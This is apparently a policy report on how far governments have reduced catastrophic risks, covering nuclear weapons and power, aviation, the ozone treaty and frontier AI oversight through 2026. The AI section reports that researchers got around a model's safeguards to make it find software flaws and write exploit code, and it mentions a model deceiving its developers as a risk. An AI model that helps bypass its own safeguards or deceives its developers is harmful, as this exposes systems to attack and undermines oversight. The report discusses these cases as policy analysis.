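In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device the year before. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

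The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Members other than the five that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise not to acquire one in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors aim to notice quickly if a country diverts enough for one bomb, which they put at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go straight into a weapon, they aim to notice within about a month.

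IAEA inspections are good at detecting cheating at declared sites, but they can miss secret work elsewhere. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly worked on enriching uranium in the 1980s, partly at the same complex that inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it. The treaty leaves punishment to the UN Security Council and individual governments. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

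The gap between Kennedy's numbers and today's nine nuclear-armed countries doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if American policy failed, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb never decided to. Comparing members with non-members also has the same selection problem as workplace inspections, in reverse. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons sign most readily, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing.

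Other policies also mattered. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection, and Washington pressed hard on allies that tried to build nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while the United States was pushing it to give up a secret weapons programme. American officials also stopped Taiwan's programme, first in the 1970s and finally in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist told them how far it had got. The threat of losing American support was the main restraint in these cases.

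But the treaty probably had an effect of its own. Inspections made it harder to cheat secretly and let neighbours hold back without having to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman think the same condition could prevent an AI race. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for countries' reasons for joining and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. A statistical adjustment cannot capture everything a government wants, so this is moderate evidence. Governments acting together seem to have prevented several countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty seems to account for an important but uncertain part of that.

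Governments had also created some of the danger. In December 1953 President Eisenhower called for sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and the Atomic Energy Commission helped spread it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Exporting countries responded by agreeing on common export controls.

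Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, so their gradual spread might prevent wars. If he was right, fewer nuclear states would not mean less risk. Sagan answered that every new nuclear state must set up its own organization to guard its weapons, with the same weaknesses he had found in the American one and often with less money. The accidents at Goldsboro and Thule support Sagan's argument.

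### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders intended to speed up the development of nuclear power. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause some harm. According to the NRC, the order also required a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new reactors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

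Both parties were concerned about slow licensing, and in 2024 Congress had already voted, with support from both, to make the NRC revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Coal and gas kill far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so a delay that doesn't improve safety also causes deaths when fossil fuels supply the electricity instead. The AEC's history shows the danger of a regulator promoting the industry it oversees, but a regulator that ignores the industry's benefits can also make bad decisions.

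In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page plan from the NRC. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described changes to licensing and oversight that would apply to both existing and new plants. The first major change to be finalized concerns designs that the Energy Department or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has already authorized and tested. Under the executive order, NRC reviewers should look only at new risks, not those that these departments have already dealt with.

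This could bring back part of the AEC's conflict of interest, because the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and would also supply safety judgements about it. The final rule has more safeguards than the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement. The rule's effect on safety will depend on how closely NRC staff check the evidence they receive, and no reactor has run under it long enough to provide data.

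In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the ACRS, the panel that had raised doubts about the reactor near Detroit. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the panel will now focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, which may well free experts from routine reviews. But the panel's most important warning, that molten fuel could break through containment, was about a familiar type of reactor that manufacturers had made bigger. The new rule still lets the panel examine emerging safety issues, so it could take up a similar problem today if someone recognized it as an emerging issue.

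## Where has state involvement cut a catastrophic risk, and what was different?

The finance, telecommunications and nuclear accident cases are a one-sided sample. Most became famous because something went wrong, which gave investigators a reason, and sometimes the legal power, to find out which officials had failed. There is usually no such investigation when officials prevent a disaster.

The harm that US regulators prevented by blocking thalidomide is known only because other countries sold the drug. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States. The 1938 drug law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hold back a new drug if the evidence of its safety was inadequate, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the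 drug to birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, including 17 known cases in the United States, some of them from samples that the company had given to doctors. If West Germany and Britain had also kept the drug off sale, people might think Kelsey had only delayed a useful sleeping pill.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

Social scientists call this problem *selection on the outcome*. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and reached a different conclusion each time. Repressing trade unions, for example, seemed to help growth in South Korea and Taiwan, which researchers had studied because they grew fast, but the link largely disappeared across a wider range of developing countries.

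Suppose governments supervise 100 dangerous industries and leave 100 equally dangerous ones alone. Disasters occur in 5 of the supervised industries and 20 of the others, so supervision has cut the risk by three quarters. A researcher who studies only the 5 disasters under supervision will find that supervision failed in every case.

A fair sample would start from a list of hazards drawn up without knowing which had ended badly. It would include hazards that governments ignored, and it would record near misses and exposure, such as flights or reactor-years. A handful of cases drawn at random would not be enough. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) uses a computer simulation to show that very small random samples often look quite unlike the population they come from. *Insights and Pitfalls* discusses another problem, which is that researchers disagree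 about the right comparison group. A forecaster could compare AI with every regulated industry or only with technologies that could kill millions, and might get different answers.

Nobody has such a list for catastrophes, so the next best check is to examine apparent successes as closely as the failures. Aviation, the ozone layer and American nuclear power after Three Mile Island all have unusually good numbers. But people know about these cases because they went well, so they are a selected sample too, and any feature they share could be a coincidence.

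### Aviation

An airline crash kills a few hundred people at most, far short of a national disaster, but governments have worked on the problem for a century and kept excellent records. A study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, reported in Fortune (2025), found that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer. At 4 billion boardings a year, about 11,400 passengers would die annually at the old rate and about 290 at the new one.

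In the United States, one agency investigates plane crashes and another writes the safety rules. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The board can compel evidence but cannot issue rules. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must respond to them, and it often criticizes the FAA.

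Regulators also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such incidents and passed on the lessons.

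It is harder to say how much of the improvement the state caused. In newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024), Barnett credits mainly technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a collision. But Congress ordered collision-warning systems for large airliners in 1987, a year after two aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb and killed 82 people. Airlines lose customers when they crash, so some of this equipment would have spread anyway. Between 2018 and 2022 the risk roughly halved even in the countries with the worst records, which suggests that everyone gains from better aircraft. Flying is still far more dangerous in those countries, although their airlines use many of the same aircraft models. Weak regulation, poverty or bad airports could explain the gap.

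Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply upward. The sensor gave false readings on both flights, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

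The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know. Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA also delegated during the decades when flying became much safer. But Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to fly the MAX without expensive new training, so the employees checking the aircraft worked for a company that would lose money if they found a serious problem.

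The FAA's decision after the first crash is more troubling. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, two days after China did, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Regulators could correct this mistake because each crash killed hundreds of people and left wreckage to study. They would have no such chance with a technology whose first serious accident killed millions.

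### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a global hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every country eventually joined. By the Ozone Secretariat's count, governments have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

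The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

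The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, because weather also affects the hole. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, covering 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak. But NOAA (2026) reports that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

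In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting these chemicals, would prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

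Both estimates probably overstate the treaty's effect, because they assume that nobody would have acted without it. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official figures from the 1980s that put the treaty's benefit to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its cost at $21 billion. If the country had acted alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. By the earlier inequality, even a government that counted only 2% of the loss would have adopted the safeguard. Most of the benefit went to people not yet born, whom governments often neglect, but the cost was so small that this neglect hardly mattered.

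The cost was small partly because chemical companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped opposing international limits in 1986. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. CFCs also warm the planet, so the switch still reduced warming overall. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that their world production and consumption peaked in 2023.

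Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the effect on ozone had probably been very small so far, but that recovery could be delayed by about two years if most of the new CFC-11 had gone into foam, which releases it slowly.

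The monitoring network that caught the cheating is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–29, but not on new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade. The treaty also exempts chemicals used as raw materials for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks from this use slow the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, these leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

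### Nuclear operators policing each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every nuclear plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to each company's reason to care how the others ran their plants, since the public would blame the whole industry for the next accident.

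Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but Rees describes annual private meetings where chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. The industry's insurer also charged less for better plants.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were still failing, and the top executives left. Rees thinks peer pressure worked partly because the NRC could close a plant that ignored it.

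Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. They are a useful count of near misses because each one means that something went wrong. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but that is weak evidence of improvement, because at the worldwide rate of one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the United States would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting this far without one. INPO shares credit for the improvement with the NRC, which imposed many new requirements after the accident, and with competitive electricity markets, which rewarded owners for keeping plants running.

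Both bodies have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's inspector general found that the cost to the company had influenced the decision.

Chemical companies set up a similar scheme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. In its early years it had no outside inspections and no penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its American members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, so self-policing seems to need someone who can punish companies that break the rules.

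### What the successes shared

In these cases people could measure the hazard or its causes, and feedback usually came quickly. There was also an investigator or regulator with no duty to promote the industry, a substitute or cheap fix, and a government that itself gained from safety. Each condition has at least one exception.

Measurement reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Silicon Valley Bank was failing its own tests months before it collapsed, and supervisors still acted too late. Fast feedback also depends on someone acting on it. Before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the FAA had records of 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters there in just over three years.

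State involvement can also succeed when feedback is slow. The officials who signed the Montreal Protocol could not expect to see the ozone layer recover while they were in office. They relied on a good theory of how CFCs destroy ozone, and on instruments that could measure the chemicals in the air long before the layer recovered.

Naval Reactors both built reactors and judged their safety, yet had an excellent record. The FAA also had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, and flying had already become several times safer by then. Independence may matter most when the agency promoting a technology is under pressure to cut corners, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. An outside investigator who can publish the regulator's mistakes may be a good partial substitute for an independent regulator.

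Nobody found a substitute for flying, but airlines added safeguards that cost little compared with the price of an aircraft. Low cost is therefore a more general condition for reducing risk than having a substitute. Even a cheap safeguard may not be adopted promptly, though. The Soviet Union could have modified its RBMK reactors in 1983, but did so only after one exploded.

Greece's prime minister had his calls tapped despite his government's interest in safety, because officials did not know that the network was open to tapping. Companies' interests may matter as much as the government's. Airlines wanted to avoid crashes, DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and nuclear operators feared accidents at one another's plants, so some of the fall in risk that seems due to the state might have happened without it.

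### Scoring the historical cases

The scores below are judgements, and anyone who knows that a case ended well will be tempted to score the government's control higher. The risk column compares each case with what would probably have happened without the government's action.

| Case | Attention | Control | Did the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drug approval | High: scandals in 1937 and 1962 | High: companies need permission to sell | Yes: thalidomide harmed few American babies |
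| Secret software flaws | Low: few officials knew of the review process | Low: thieves apparently took the NSA's code | Apparently not: attackers used it worldwide |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | High: they had their own regulator | Medium: it limited holdings but not risky guarantees | No: the implied guarantee encouraged risk |
| SEC and investment banks | Low: 20 staff for five firms | Low: firms could leave | Little change: staff saw problems and did not act |
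| Silicon Valley Bank | Medium: the team grew late | Low in practice: strong powers, rarely used | No: supervisors acted too late |
| Deposit insurance | High: thousands of banks had failed | High: the government guarantees the money | Yes for runs by small savers, though banks took more risk |
| Bank capital since 2008 | High: the crash had just happened | High: banks held far more capital | Probably: crises should be less severe |
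| Greek wiretaps | Low: nobody expected the attack | Low: officials did not know of the weakness | No: wiretap functions gave intruders a way in |
| American telephone networks | High after Salt Typhoon | Low: the FCC withdrew its ruling | No sign of it: the FBI called the threat ongoing |
| British telephone networks | High: the Huawei dispute | High: a ban, then duties with fines | Unknown: regulators rarely publish breaches |
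| Atomic Energy Commission | High: reactors were a national priority | High: it licensed every plant | Mixed: it set safety rules but rushed growth |
| American nuclear weapons | High: leaders feared accidental war | High: the state owned every bomb | No overall: the weapons created the danger, though some fixes reduced it |
| Chernobyl | Low: warnings in 1983 led to no changes | High: the state owned and ran the plant | No until after the accident |
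| Fukushima | Low for tsunamis, high for building plants | Low over safety: companies weakened the rules | No: known dangers went uncorrected |
| US Navy reactors | High: Rickover reviewed details himself | High: the Navy ran the ships and reactors | Yes, compared with a fleet run like the Soviet one |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | High: a priority for the major powers | Medium: inspectors can miss secret sites | Probably: fewer countries sought the bomb |
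| Airline safety | High: crashes make news | High: rules bind every airline | Yes, though technology did much of the work |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Low before the crashes | Low: Boeing did most of the checking | No until regulators grounded it |
| Montreal Protocol | High after the ozone hole | High: near-total phase-out | Yes: the layer is recovering |
| INPO | High after Three Mile Island | Medium: peers press, the NRC can close plants | Probably: far fewer emergency shutdowns |

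Cases with high government attention include every result in the last column. The risk fell clearly only in cases with high government control, but the Soviet state also had high control at Chernobyl, and the disaster still happened.

### How frontier AI compares

Developers can measure how often a model fails a particular test, which is something like a count of near misses, but nobody can yet measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. Feedback on ozone was slow, but a well-tested theory made up for this by connecting what people could measure to the disaster. AI has no such theory. Feedback on ordinary AI failures is quick because millions of people use the models and companies can change them within days, but the worst outcomes might leave no chance for a second attempt.

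The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated hacks, was the closest thing the United States had to an independent crash investigator, and the government dismissed its members in 2025. Narrower or less capable models can replace the most capable ones in many jobs, but a company or army that wants the best model available has no substitute. Governments have a strong interest in avoiding a global catastrophe, and also in building powerful AI before their rivals do.

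An AI version of INPO has some appeal, because a serious accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them. But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they could teach one another how to run a plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they would be sharing methods with their rivals. The developers would also need a regulator that could shut down a member that ignored the others.

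## What have governments controlled in frontier AI by the end of 2026?

No American agency has general legal authority to keep a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to doing so anyway by using an export law, and two of the world's most capable models went offline for two weeks or more. This is the clearest case so far of a government making a frontier developer do something it would not otherwise have done. Most government action on AI in 2025 and 2026 was less coercive, and there is much less evidence that any of it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

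### Attention fell, then rose

Governments met at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India a year later. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

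Washington reversed much of this in response to a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos to selected companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix their own security flaws, and warned that hackers could use such a model as a weapon. By May the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director had joined discussions of Mythos, according to PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg. That month CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which Cameron (2026) described as a sharp change in the administration's position.

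This sequence fits Barnett's view that advances in the models, more than campaigning, make governments pay attention. It also suggests that officials pay attention when an advance threatens computer systems they are responsible for. They had heard about extinction for years, but Mythos could break into those systems.

Official speech has grown much faster than official spending. On 29 September Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order changes the government's vocabulary but not what developers do. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's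 science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up to coordinate work on software flaws.

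Members of Congress have written many AI bills. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft (a text that legislators circulate for comment) of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is more than 250 pages long and would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, publish transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to EY (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

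Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

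### A voluntary order

Trump called off a signing of the AI order on 21 May. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft had asked developers to give the government access to their models 90 days before publication. The final order asked for up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight. The reduction is a good example of Bowen's tactic of cutting a policy down until everyone will accept it.

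Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

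In Hood and his colleagues' terms for risk regulation, the order creates a detector (the test) and a director (the threshold) but no effector (a means of changing developers' behavior). The Congressional Research Service points out that developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order also applies only to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not be covered on those grounds.

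The administration finished the details of its testing framework in August and showed them to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to publish them, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they were still secret a month later. There are good reasons to hide the questions on a test of hacking ability, but it is harder to see why the rules on what happens when a model does alarmingly well need to be secret too. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government ever objected to a release.

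### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend their systems. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

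A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The department has not published the letter or named its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but never one as broad as this.

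Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime that its June order had disclaimed ten days earlier. There was no legal contradiction, because Section 3(c) limits only how people may read that order and leaves older laws unchanged. But a forecaster who had taken the order as proof that Washington would not block models would have been wrong within two weeks.

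By the earlier definition, this was almost complete control, because the letter raised the chance that Anthropic would withdraw its flagship product three days after launch from close to zero to close to one. The government wanted foreigners to lose access, but Americans lost it too, a side effect the government had not asked for.

The effect on risk was much smaller. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had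 an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

The suspension also cut off access for the people using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. The government restored access for some American organizations two weeks later, on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interferes more often with harmless programming. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He appears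 to have used the word much more broadly than alignment researchers do.

Anthropic's later promises may matter more than the filter. It offered government testers expanded early access to its models and safeguards, computing power, staff to work alongside them, and prompt notice of serious ways to bypass its safeguards. It also began drafting a common scale for rating such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. If officials had used it in June, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on how much it added to existing tools.

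*Fable's Return and Fallout* suggests a harm that would take longer to appear. Countries whose access Washington cut off overnight now have a stronger reason to build their own frontier models, and more projects could speed up the race.

### What officials get by asking

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that OpenAI restricted the model at the administration's request, and that the order's voluntary framework was still unfinished. OpenAI released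 the model more widely in July.

OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, as Anthropic had done with the first Mythos in April. But a company competing for customers probably would not have let officials choose its customers if nobody had asked. Refusing must also have looked riskier after 12 June. Herd predicted this quiet kind of control in 2025.

Government intervention before release may have become routine. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of what he sees as proactive thinking. He names no models and gives no reasons for any rejection. If the report is accurate, the American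 government has far more control over frontier AI than its published rules imply. But secrecy would hide problems with this control from outside experts, as it hid the near misses Sagan described.

Such control is hard to verify, as in the case of cryptography. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI over the summer that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all paused. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

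On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The government was clearly paying attention, but the public cannot yet tell whether that changed what any researcher did.

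The NSA issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected and told organizations how to move to encryption that should resist quantum computers. Changing the encryption is a more promising way to reduce risk than pausing the research, because new encryption protects against anyone's discovery, while a pause binds only those who agree to it. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument against slowing the research, saying that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has the same conflicting interests as it did over the Windows flaw behind WannaCry.

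The public agreement between the companies and the White House is much weaker. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, a separate team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Unlike INPO, the accord has no regulator behind it, though the Commerce letter may serve as an informal substitute.

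Owning shares in AI companies would probably add little to government control over them. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, but it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Officials got more say over OpenAI's customers without owning any of the company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped the department and its partners from using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's tools.

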